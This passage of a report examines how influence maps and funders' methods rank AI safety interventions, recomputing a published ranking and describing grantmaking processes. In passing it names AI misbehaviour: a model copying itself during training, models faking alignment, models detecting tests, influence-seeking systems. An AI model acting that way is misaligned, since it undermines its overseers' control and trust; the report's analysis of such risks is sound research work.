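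| | T | D | R | V | Score of T, D, R | Score of T, D, V | Score of T, R, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Foreign ministry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The foundation would choose training, the disclosure law and release conditions, while the ministry would replace release conditions with verification. Both could be right, because they have different powers. Accounting for those powers improves on a list of drivers alone, which may consist mostly of things that none of the participants can change. But evaluations still don't appear in any set, even if both organisations could easily fund them, and the scores don't measure how much any intervention would reduce risk.

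In the Humber, the exercise led participants to discuss points of intervention they might not otherwise have considered. According to *Steering a Complex Adaptive System* (2015), a conference paper on the project, it was a useful starting point for debate about policy, where to act, and who can act on a factor. Discussing who can act seems particularly valuable when no single organisation is in charge, as in the Humber and in AI safety.

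The paper notes that its results are sensitive to the structure of the map, as with all network-based methods. The method also doesn't show how to adjust each driver over time once the analyst has found a suitable set. For example, a local authority might learn that it could steer the system through planning rules and waste collection, but not whether to tighten or relax either one, by how much or in what order. The paper therefore recommends treating the model as a "thinking tool" and combining it with participants' expertise. It also describes steering as a continuous process in which people act, watch how the system responds and adjust.

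Penn and colleagues also make clear that the map recorded opinions. People may draw too many arrows around whatever is controversial at the time, or around a rare but dramatic recent event. In the map's favour, they argue that decision-makers' beliefs help determine what happens. If the region's companies all think that investment depends on stable government policy, they will probably hold back when policy looks unstable, so the arrow from policy to investment will be partly true because they believe it. This makes a map more useful for predicting what the people who made it will do than for judging physical or technical facts, such as whether a process for turning straw into fuel will work.

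The project reports no decision that followed from the driver sets, and nobody seems to have checked whether the highest-ranked sets were the best places to act. Other expectations from that time are easier to check. For example, Penn and colleagues mention that the region expected to account for half of British biofuel production within five years.

### Rankings of development goals

National governments face a similar problem with the 169 targets of the Sustainable Development Goals. *Towards Systemic and Contextual Priority Setting for Implementing the 2030 Agenda* (Weitz et al., 2018) used a cross-impact matrix to rank 34 of the targets for Sweden, two from each goal. It scored how progress on each target would affect progress on each of the others, from −3 to +3, which took 1,122 judgements.

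The design avoids two of the problems with the African ranking. The scale includes harmful effects, and the scores apply to a named country, so Sweden's ranking can differ from that of a country with weaker institutions or more poverty. Weitz and colleagues also considered both direct effects and those that pass through one other target.

The choice of targets remains a weak point. Using two targets per goal leaves out 135 others, and a different pair from the goal on energy or health could have more or fewer links to the other targets. Dawes's tests on whole goals suggest that a change of source would alter some parts of such a ranking but not others. But those tests didn't cover the Swedish targets, and they measured how much a result depends on the matrix without checking whether it matches what happened.

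Development goals are nevertheless one of the few policy areas where it seems possible to partly check a matrix's rankings, because many countries report on the same indicators. A researcher could test whether countries that made early progress on the highest-ranked targets later did better on the others. National income would confound the result, since richer countries may improve on most targets at once, but a ranking that failed even this test would be hard to defend.

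### What a real check looks like

Vinayagam and colleagues (2016) applied structural controllability to a network of 6,339 human proteins and 34,813 directed interactions, using the removal test from the four-arrow map. They called a protein indispensable if the network needed more driver nodes without it, dispensable if it needed fewer, and neutral if the number stayed the same.

About 21 percent of the proteins were indispensable. Vinayagam and colleagues then compared the classes with lists of proteins affected by disease-causing mutations, proteins that viruses target and proteins that drugs act on. If the classes were unrelated to disease, about 21 percent of each list should have been indispensable, but the actual shares were higher. In data from 1,547 cancer patients, the researchers also identified 56 indispensable genes that were frequently duplicated or deleted, 46 of which nobody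 had previously linked to cancer. Those 46 links are predictions that other laboratories can test.

The check has two weaknesses. Scientists study disease-related proteins more than others and so find more of their interactions, which could affect how the proteins are classified. An overlap also doesn't prove that changes in controllability cause disease, since indispensable proteins may simply be well connected. But the lists came from outside the control analysis, and there were thousands of proteins to compare.

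A map of AI safety interventions has neither advantage, since it might have 40 items instead of 6,339 and there is no independent list of interventions known to have reduced risk. Biologists can also switch off a gene in one group of cells and leave it on in another, whereas a country usually passes a disclosure law once. If safety then improves, the cause may be the law or the public concern that led to it.

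Acting on a ranking makes it even harder to test. Suppose a funder puts most of its money into training because training ranked first, and the supply of good evaluations grows. The funder has learned something about training, but it can't check the ranking without knowing what the same money would have done for release conditions, which received none. If a serious accident then leads governments to tighten the rules, the original map will also be out of date before anyone can assess it.

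Some arrows are easier to test than the whole ranking. A training programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many evaluations those selected and those not selected had worked on three years later. This would measure the strength of the arrow from training to evaluations, though it would provide little evidence of how much those evaluations reduced risk.

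### Help with discussion

The workshops still had benefits. Filling in a matrix makes people consider pairs of factors they would otherwise have skipped, and SEMA, Arcade and colleagues, and the Humber team all mention that the process helps a group build a shared understanding. Penn and colleagues add that by running even a simple model, people can see what the arrows they drew imply and correct the map if the result contradicts something they know.

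A group can get these benefits even if the ranking is inaccurate. If a model ranks training first and an experienced evaluator objects that the bottleneck is access to AI models, the group has learned something because the ranking was wrong. But the ranking can later mislead people who weren't there and see only the table. A grant committee that reads "training ranked first" will probably take it as a finding about the world, since the table doesn't record the objection.

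The evidence that these exercises improve discussion is also thin. It comes mostly from the people who ran them, and none of these cases included a similar group that worked without the matrix. Arcade and colleagues say that simpler brainstorming workshops can produce interesting results in under three months, but regard them as a starting point for a structural analysis, not a substitute. A funder could test whether the matrix helps fairly cheaply by giving two panels two days each, one to fill in a matrix and the other for ordinary discussion. Outside experts could then compare the two sets of proposals without knowing which panel produced which.

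## Influence maps made for AI safety

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison in AI safety, but several groups have drawn maps of AI risk. Most of them rank risks, technical milestones or conditions such as competition between companies, so they offer little direct help to a funder choosing between researcher training and release conditions. The maps that include safety measures tend to leave out how those measures affect one another.

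### Advice to AI companies

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries and suggested how companies that want to build human-level AI could use them. Two of the techniques produce influence maps. Koessler and Schuett recommended causal mapping, in which a group lists events, draws arrows between them, and looks for central events and feedback loops. They endorsed cross-impact analysis slightly less strongly, saying it was "encouraged" before especially important decisions. It takes much longer than causal mapping because experts have to estimate many probabilities.

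Most of their examples concern decisions inside a company. A causal map of dangerous capabilities might show which capabilities make others possible, and therefore which to test for first. Cross-impact analysis could estimate how releasing a model would change the chance that competitors release theirs or someone founds a new company. They also reproduce a 2023 map by Losi, in which ineffective regulation can reduce support for new regulation. On the five-intervention map, this effect might be a negative arrow from a badly drafted disclosure law to release conditions.

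An analyst can find the most influential events in a cross-impact matrix by changing one estimate at a time, much as Gordon tested policies. This is more useful to a funder than a row sum, especially if the experts gave probabilities, as Koessler and Schuett advise. But Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy. They also warn that the simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones, a serious drawback for anyone worried about catastrophes.

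Koessler and Schuett describe the links in a cross-impact matrix as correlations, which is another problem for a funder who wants to use the results to choose interventions. An expert who hears that a country has passed a strict disclosure law might raise their estimate of the chance of an international agreement because they believe the law would help bring it about, or just because they infer that governments have become more worried about AI. Only the first belief is a reason to fund work on the law.

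Another of the ten techniques, bow tie analysis, puts safety measures on the diagram. The group writes an undesired event in the middle, such as a model copying itself during training, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It then adds measures that might prevent the event, such as keeping the model off the internet, and measures that might limit the damage, such as automatically detecting copies. However, the diagram doesn't show how the measures interact. A company that used both techniques might still have no map of how its interventions interact, because the other map, which does show interactions, usually leaves out interventions.

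### Early warning signs

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses a map to work out which AI advances governments should watch for. Experts list the milestones on the way to some major change and draw an arrow from each milestone to any others it makes possible. A "canary" is a milestone that has many outgoing arrows or is the only route to an important later milestone. Evaluations would meet both criteria on the four-arrow map.

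The method was tried on AI that could match an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields, who said what they thought was holding machine learning back. Three candidates emerged: representations that separate the elements of an input so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and reasoning about things that aren't directly visible.

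The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, and the arrows determined which milestones counted as canaries. They call the map "far from definitive" and note that new connections could turn other milestones into canaries. They still think an uncertain map is better than the realistic alternative, which is individual scholars' ad hoc guesses.

This argument is fairly strong for monitoring. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, since watching a few unimportant milestones is better than missing an important one. The argument is weaker for grants, because a funder with enough money for two programmes can't fund eight to be safe.

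The map also doesn't show whether anyone should try to reach the milestones sooner. An AI company and a regulator could agree on every arrow but disagree about whether to speed up or delay a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone worry that their method could speed up AI progress by pointing researchers to the most productive problems.

Their method should at least be testable, and they say the way to learn how accurate it is is to track its predictions. For example, they expected good representations to underpin both grammar and mathematical reasoning, and AI models have since become very good at both. But it's hard to say whether the representations came first, because there is no agreed test for when a model has them. A map meant to be checked later would need observable milestones.

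### Scenarios from separate ratings

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) covered much more of the social and political side of AI. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as international governance and the speed of progress, each with three or four possible conditions, for a total of 47. They received 42 completed surveys on the impact of each condition and 79 on its likelihood. The respondents ranged from enthusiasts to people working in AI safety.

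The conditions with the highest impact were a very fast jump in AI capabilities (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1), an arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). The published scores also make it possible to compare the worst and best conditions within a dimension:

| Dimension | Highest-impact condition | Lowest-impact condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Arms race, 0.86 | Cooperation, 0.13 | 0.73 |
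| Corporate safety standards | Decrease, 0.79 | Ideal, 0.12 | 0.67 |
| International governance | Weak, 0.73 | Strong, 0.15 | 0.58 |

The respondents rated how disruptive each condition would be. They did not estimate how far any programme could move the world from an arms race towards cooperation, or what the programme would cost, so their ratings do not establish that funders should work on race dynamics first. Kilian and colleagues list governance and corporate standards, but not race dynamics, among the areas that policy can change directly.

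The links between conditions are less informative than the ratings. Koessler and Schuett describe the study as an application of cross-impact analysis, but Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge every condition independently, then treated strong correlations between the scores as links in a network. Two conditions could be strongly correlated simply because people who worry about AI give both high ratings.

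The scores for pairs of conditions have a similar problem, since each is the average of two separate ratings. Human-level AI has an impact of 0.74 and a competitive transition to advanced AI has an impact of 0.50, so the pair gets about 0.62. Many people would expect the combination to be worse than either condition alone, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two ratings.

The arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years is one of the four conditions that connect the network's two main clusters. That may show how central timelines are to people's thinking about AI, but a timeline isn't an intervention that anyone can fund. Kilian and colleagues mainly wanted to build scenarios, and they produced four, ranging from slow, decentralised progress to a sudden jump outside the West. A funder could use these to check whether a plan would work in several futures, but the study doesn't rank plans.

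### Rankings of factors and risks

The closest thing to a published MICMAC ranking of interventions comes from AI ethics. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used about 150 publications and a survey to collect 20 factors that encourage organisations to develop AI ethically. It sorted the factors into eight groups, then classified the groups by how much each drives the others and how much it depends on them. Human resources, coordination, stakeholders, and a group called "strategy & matrices" came out as strong drivers that depend little on the other groups.

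Half of the groups are therefore drivers, so the result doesn't narrow the choice much. The groups are also too broad to fund. Akbar and colleagues prioritised the individual factors with a different method, fuzzy TOPSIS, which scores options against several criteria and ranks them by how close they come to an ideal option. The top-ranked factors included building diverse teams and appointing people to oversee AI ethics. An organisation can do these things, but their ranking doesn't come from the influence analysis.

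Akbar and colleagues had three outside experts repeat the search for factors in ten of the publications. The experts' agreement with the research team was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This supports the team's reading of the literature, but it isn't evidence that another panel would have drawn the same arrows.

Larger expert studies have ranked risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 categories of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. About 79 percent of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and only 4 percent of those who gave an employer worked at a frontier AI company.

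*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the results with the risks that US federal documents cover. The comparison could help a funder find risks that worry experts but get little attention from government. It wouldn't show which intervention to fund, because there may be no known way to reduce a serious and neglected risk.

Other recent work proposes or draws maps without ranking the items on them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) urges policymakers to map the actors, incentives and feedback loops around AI to find "structural leverage points", where small interventions have disproportionate effects. Influence maps are generally made in the hope of finding such points, but a group still needs a way to recognise them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) introduces a graphical language for systems with many AI agents, uses it to describe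 what could go wrong in electricity grids and social welfare, and produces a taxonomy of risks.

### Pathways from hazard to harm

Risk pathway models include interventions more naturally, because they describe how a particular harm would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses flowcharts to find measures that could interrupt six kinds of catastrophe, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Each flowchart starts with a hazard, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and continues through an event to its consequences.

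Chin also lists measures for broad types of risk. For deliberate misuse, these include checking customers' identities and protecting models from theft. Chin doesn't rank the measures, and the flowcharts contain no probabilities.

Adding probabilities to an influence map would change which interventions look important. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, with invented probabilities of 50, 20 and 10 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The overall risk is 1 percent, and halving the probability of any one step reduces it to 0.5 percent. The best place to act is therefore whichever step's probability takes the fewest resources to halve. Ranking by influence would favour the first step, because the others come after it.

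The calculation is more complicated if several routes lead to the same harm, because blocking one step achieves little if an attacker can go around it. Chin classifies attacks with biological and similar weapons as a linear risk, which can fairly be described as a sequence of steps, but recommends other techniques for risks with feedback loops and cascading failures. An arms race between states probably belongs in the latter group.

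Some researchers want to make pathway models more quantitative. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on earlier work on expert elicitation, fault trees and Bayesian networks. In a Bayesian network, each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes, so an analyst can calculate how changing one event affects the chance of a catastrophe. The network can also represent joint effects, such as the combined effect of trained staff and access to a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a conceptual model with risks for particular pathways. These probabilities will often be difficult to estimate, but a mistaken estimate would at least be about a specific part of the model.

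The main differences between these maps and rankings are as follows:

| Work | What it covers | Source of the links | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Whittlestone | Milestones in AI | The researchers' own judgement | Milestones to watch |
| Kilian and colleagues | Possible future conditions | Correlations between ratings | Conditions |
| Akbar and colleagues | Factors that encourage ethical AI | Interpretive structural modelling | Groups of factors, then actions by another method |
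| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Categories of risk | None | Risks |
| Chin | Steps from hazard to harm | Example scenarios | Nothing, though it lists interventions |

### Recomputing a published ranking

LongtermWiki, an experimental reference site written by AI models, has published an influence ranking much closer to AI safety. One of its pages ranks 22 "parameters", which are conditions rather than interventions. "Epistemic health", roughly a society's ability to work out what is true, ranks first. According to the page, the strengths of the links are guesses, so the ranking is poor evidence about AI. But the page lists individual links, so readers can test how much the ranking depends on the method.

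The printed scores can't be reproduced from the list of links, which has 14 links among 17 of the parameters and leaves the other five unconnected. Epistemic health has an outgoing score of 8 but only one outgoing link in the list. The page may show only some of the links behind the scores, or the scores may not have been calculated from links.

Racing intensity ranks first on direct influence if every listed link counts as 1, regardless of sign or strength. It has two outgoing links, to safety culture and to the safety-capability gap, which is how far safety work lags behind what AI systems can do. Epistemic health ties with 11 other parameters at one link each.

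Information authenticity ranks first instead when indirect paths count. Its only outgoing link starts a chain of five links that ends at racing intensity. Authenticity therefore reaches seven parameters, while racing intensity reaches two. This map has no loops, so the ranking doesn't alternate as it did on the feedback map.

The order depends on retention. The scores below apply it to the first link as well, as DEMATEL does, which doesn't affect the order:

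| Retention | Racing intensity | Information authenticity | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Racing intensity |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Eight parameters tied |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.48 | Information authenticity |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 7.00 | Information authenticity |

The order reverses at exactly 0.5. At that value, racing gets 0.5 for each of its two links, or 1 in total. A parameter whose only link leads to racing gets 0.5 for that link plus half of racing's score for the links beyond it, which is also 1. The same is true at each step further back, so all seven parameters that lead to racing tie with it. Among these eight, the parameters closest to racing rank highest below 0.5, and the ones furthest away rank highest above it.

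Probably no one can know whether the right retention for such a map is 0.4 or 0.6. DEMATEL doesn't help, because it sets retention to one divided by the largest row sum. That sum is 2 here, so retention is 0.5, which produces the eight-way tie. Adding a third link out of racing would reduce retention to one third and put racing clearly first.

The link strengths given on the page can break the tie. If strong links score 3 and medium links score 2, DEMATEL gives racing 1.00 and authenticity 0.90, because some of the links between the two are only medium. But this ranking depends on strengths that were guessed. Epistemic health doesn't take sole first place on any of these measures.

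### Drivers on the same map

The minimum inputs theorem gives five driver nodes for the 17 connected parameters. They are the five parameters with no incoming links: information authenticity, human expertise, concentration of AI control, economic stability and international coordination. Only human expertise is also in the page's own top five. Each of the five unconnected parameters would also need a separate signal, so the full map would need ten driver nodes.

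Economic stability and international coordination are drivers only because the page lists no causes for them. Suppose someone added a link from safety culture to human expertise, reasoning that careful companies keep people who can do the work without AI. Human expertise would then no longer be a driver, and the two lists would have nothing in common.

Removing a link can also change how many drivers the map needs. The safety-capability gap has two listed causes, racing intensity and alignment robustness (roughly, how reliably AI systems keep to their intended goals). Without the link from alignment robustness, the gap and safety culture would each have racing intensity as their only listed cause, so they would form a dilation. The map would then need a sixth driver, which could be either the gap or safety culture.

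This example shows that a plausible-looking map can rank either end of a long chain first, depending on a number that nobody has measured. It doesn't show how often such reversals happen on other maps. This map is very sparse, with 14 of 272 possible links, and given what Tripathi and colleagues found about sparse matrices, a fuller map might well be more stable. A group of experts might also agree on better links than an AI model produced.

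Choosing an outcome makes the retention problem much less serious. For a funder who cares only about the safety-capability gap, racing is one link away from the outcome and authenticity is six links away. If 0.6 of an effect survives each link, a change in racing affects the gap about 13 times as much as an equal change in authenticity, even though authenticity has the higher overall score. Racing stays ahead of authenticity at any retention below 1. Alignment robustness also links directly to the gap and matches racing on this measure, although no parameter with an outgoing link has a lower total influence score.

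## How funders and researchers choose priorities now

AI safety funders mostly choose grants without an influence map. They estimate how much good a grant would do, defer to people whose judgement they trust, and invite proposals in areas they favour. Some of these methods account for how interventions depend on one another, but often only because a grantmaker happens to know about the connection.

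### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders influenced by effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, often compare problems by asking three questions. How much good would solving the problem do? How much of it would extra effort solve? And how little effort does it get already? The careers organisation 80,000 Hours and others express these as ratios for importance, tractability and neglectedness, which multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

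good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel on the right-hand side. Suppose the world spends $50 million a year on model evaluations, each percentage point of the problem solved is worth 10 units of good, and a 1 percent increase in resources would solve 0.1 percentage points. An extra $1 million is a 2 percent increase, so it would do 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good.

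This formula's results depend less on how the analyst draws the categories than DEMATEL's do. If an analyst splits evaluations into two equal halves, each half is worth 5 units per percentage point instead of 10, but $1 million now increases that half's funding by 4 percent, so the answer is still 2.

The formula leaves out dependence between problems because it considers one at a time and holds spending on the others fixed. Suppose evaluations are at level 4, a disclosure law is at level 1, and the good they do together is the product of the two levels. One more unit of evaluations adds 1 to the total, and one more unit of the law adds 4. Adding both raises the total from 4 to 10, a gain of 6, although the separate estimates sum to 5. Strengthening the law by one unit also doubles the value of the next unit of evaluations, from 1 to 2.

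Both original estimates were correct when the analyst made them. The error comes from adding them together, or from using the old score for evaluations after somebody has funded the law. An analyst can avoid it by rescoring everything after each large grant, but the formula doesn't include this step. Neglectedness can even change the score in the wrong direction, since a funder who groups laws and evaluations together will see new money for laws as a reason to give less to evaluations.

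### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The formula gives the value of one extra dollar, but a funder also has to decide when to stop giving to one group and start giving to another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, addresses this directly with what it calls the S-Process, where the S stands for simulation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve grant evaluators, called recommenders. For every application, each recommender specifies a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good another dollar would do as the grant grows. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves. Jaan Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values deferring to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating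 the money, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender thinks that the first dollar given to a training programme does 10 units of good, and that this value falls steadily to zero at $1 million. For an evaluation group, the first dollar does 6 units of good, and the value falls steadily to zero at $2 million. A funder with $1 million who ranked the two and funded only the top one would give it all to training, where the last dollars would do almost nothing. If the funder instead gave each dollar to whichever group would do more good with it, training would get about $540,000 and evaluations about $460,000, at which point another dollar would do about 4.6 units of good in either place.

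The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had estimated. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86 percent went to AI. The recommenders worked in three tracks: a Main Track with six people, and Freedom and Fairness Tracks with three each. The fund also created a "synthetic mean recommender", whose curves were an average of everyone's. These are some of the results, in thousands of dollars:

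| Grantee | Work | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Training researchers | 289 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| METR | Evaluating AI models | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research and advocacy | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| SecureDNA | Screening DNA orders | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI | Research on AI governance | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |

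The Main and Freedom Tracks recommended similar totals, about $15 million and $14 million, but only 46 of the 88 entries in the published table received money from both. Thirty received money from only one track. Receiving nothing from a track doesn't prove that its recommenders thought poorly of an applicant, because someone else may already have covered the applicant's needs. Still, it seems clear that the choice of recommenders made a large difference to many organisations.

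Tallinn's choice of whom to trust also affected how funding was allocated. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but its three members directed $14 million, nearly twice as much per person as Main Track members.

The curves handle diminishing returns well, but each one depends only on the size of that applicant's own grant, which causes trouble when two projects need each other. For example, one applicant might train evaluators and another might negotiate access to AI models, with neither able to achieve anything without the other. A recommender who assumes the other project will go unfunded should enter zero for both, so neither gets any money. A recommender who assumes the other will be funded should credit each with the full benefit, which counts it twice. Recommenders can notice this in discussion and change their curves, but the software cannot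 detect the connection.

The process does account for one kind of dependence, between donors. Applicants could choose to receive part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if others give too. The algorithm rated these applicants higher because it counted the good that the outside money would do. METR took $428,000 of its $548,000 as a matching pledge. The curves can also guide other donors after Tallinn has stopped giving. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists recommended funding beyond the amounts he provided.

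The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The three tracks account for $14 million to $28 million of this, and the rest is for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. A round takes six to eight months, so the fund also makes faster "speculation grants", which usually arrive within a month of approval. Over 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so the people who approve these small early grants largely decide which applications the recommenders see.

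### Calls for proposals

Other funders choose the subjects first and then wait for applications. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. In its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which closed in April 2025, it listed 21 areas that it thought offered "high leverage". It marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether human oversight would hold up against misaligned AI systems and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a higher bar for three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

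Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. If it looked promising, staff asked for research plans, a timeline and a budget, then held a short video call for small grants or longer discussions for large ones. They could also ask applicants to explain how a project related to the dangers that motivated the call, such as an AI system acquiring goals that conflict with its developers' goals. New organisations had to meet a higher standard than existing ones.

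Coefficient Giving said that its list of areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew and was not meant as an objective list of the most important ones. This is a sensible way to avoid funding work that nobody on the staff can judge, but it can also keep an area off the list because no one on the staff has studied it.

The descriptions of the areas contain part of an influence map. For example, Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to apply interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to finding adversarial inputs, removing dangerous knowledge, monitoring a model's internal activity and estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour. All four are close to other areas on the list. A research group could map these links in an afternoon, but it would still have to estimate how much interpretability had helped. Coefficient Giving starred this applied work as a favourite but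 did not star most of the more basic interpretability areas. A ranking that counted all of each area's downstream effects might have put the basic work first.

Later calls cover other subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance took expressions of interest until January 2026, and Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a related programme on AI and health in poorer countries. The UK government's AI Security Institute supports alignment research through the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with partners including its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* sought projects on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer.

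| Call | Total | Size of grants | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | About $40 million | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | April 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI and global health | $10 million to $30 million | | August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £15 million at launch | Up to £1 million | |
| Astralis Foundation, middle powers | About $10 million | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | October 2026 |

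Astralis came closest to organising a funding call around how interventions depend on one another. It asked for work to help middle powers recognise what is at stake, build leverage, and use it to make AI safer. Each step is of limited use without the one before, since a plan for using leverage, for example, won't help a country that has none. Together the steps form a theory of change, an account of how an activity is supposed to lead to the result a funder wants. A funder who takes their order seriously should ask which step is currently holding up the rest. Astralis also wanted projects that would help the great powers coordinate and bring more people into the field.

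Founders Pledge (2026), which advises donors, makes a similar argument about regulators. The EU's AI Office gained binding powers over frontier AI in August 2026, and the American and British institutes test models through voluntary arrangements. Founders Pledge points out that all three are small teams that need to grow rapidly. This argument usefully identifies a specific shortage of staff, which researcher training could ease. More trained researchers would support evaluations, which in turn support release conditions.

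Much of this knowledge never appears in a call for proposals. Grantmakers also look for projects by asking what good organisations lack, what nobody is working on, and who might start something new. They introduce people and suggest hires. If three evaluation teams tell a grantmaker that they can't get access to models, the grantmaker learns of an obstacle that a panel scoring "evaluations" from 0 to 3 might miss. But the funder may lose that knowledge when the grantmaker leaves.

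### Funders who depend on one another

Interventions also depend on each other through their funders. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The grant proved useful partly because the team already existed when it was unexpectedly needed. An influence map leaves out this kind of readiness unless somebody thinks to add it.

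Stan is mainly concerned about where the next funding will come from. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but independent scrutiny of AI companies could come to depend on those companies' market value.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that several large safety funders have much of their wealth tied to AI, so their budgets could all shrink at once. One commenter thought this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That argument is reasonable if slow technical progress causes the crash, but weaker if models keep improving while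 profits collapse, or if a few months without income close an evaluation team that took years to assemble. In either case, it would be a mistake to count these funders as independent sources of support.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues for more donors, partly because they could help build a more effective coalition. But with more donors, each would like the others to pay first. On Lightcone Commons, a platform built by people who worked on the S-Process software, participants split the cost of a project in proportion to how much they are giving in that round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. This solves the problem for donors who want to fund the same project, but it doesn't help them coordinate funding for two projects that depend on each other.

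### Researchers' lists of priorities

The broadest recent attempt by researchers to set priorities is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a meeting that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society groups. The organisers started from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, then revised it several times in response to comments, keeping the points most people agreed on.

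The document sorts research into four areas: risk assessment, development of safer systems, control after deployment, and the resilience of society. It highlights topics that recent events have made urgent, such as safeguards for models that anyone can download and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. But it doesn't rank the topics or suggest how to divide a budget among them.

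Looking for agreement also affects what gets onto the list. A research direction that half the participants considered vital and half considered hopeless would probably be dropped over several rounds of comments. Yet it could be a better use of a grant than something everyone mildly supports, especially if a small test would show who was right.

The Singapore Consensus does not rank priorities, but it helps show how interventions depend on one another. The contributors judged that the science for addressing AI-generated sexual abuse images is fairly mature, and that progress is mainly limited by the difficulty of getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They also thought existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives for companies to use them. If so, additional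 funding may do more good in policy than in technical research. The contributors could not compare the two because they had excluded research on AI policy from the document's scope.

Surveys can produce an explicit ranking of priorities. In *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research by importance and tractability. Several kinds of evaluation ranked near the top, including tests of whether AI systems help with weapons or engage in deception. Research funders can use these results more directly than the survey of 272 experts on risks described earlier, because they fund areas of research rather than risks.

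There were twice as many areas as respondents, so small differences in rank probably mean little. Like the three-ratio formula, the ratings also don't show how the value of one area depends on another. A specialist may think that interpretability matters mainly because it would improve tests for deception. That specialist has to decide privately whether to credit interpretability for the improvement, and someone else with the same beliefs might decide differently.

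Survey answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI and found that different phrasings produced very different answers. They warned against treating even the averages as an accurate guide. Their questions were about forecasts, but "how important is this area?" is at least as open to interpretation.

Fellowships set priorities less visibly, since mentors' projects determine what many new researchers learn. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects from four programmes, including MATS, and treats each one as a bet on what the field will need. If a programme trains many people in one technique this year, more people will apply for grants in it next year, and a funder could mistake the extra applications for evidence that the work is important.

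### Working backwards from success

People developing a theory of victory start with a way for the world to avoid catastrophe from AI, then work backward to what would have to be true for that to happen. The term is common among people who use scenario planning, a set of methods for testing strategies against several possible futures instead of one forecast.

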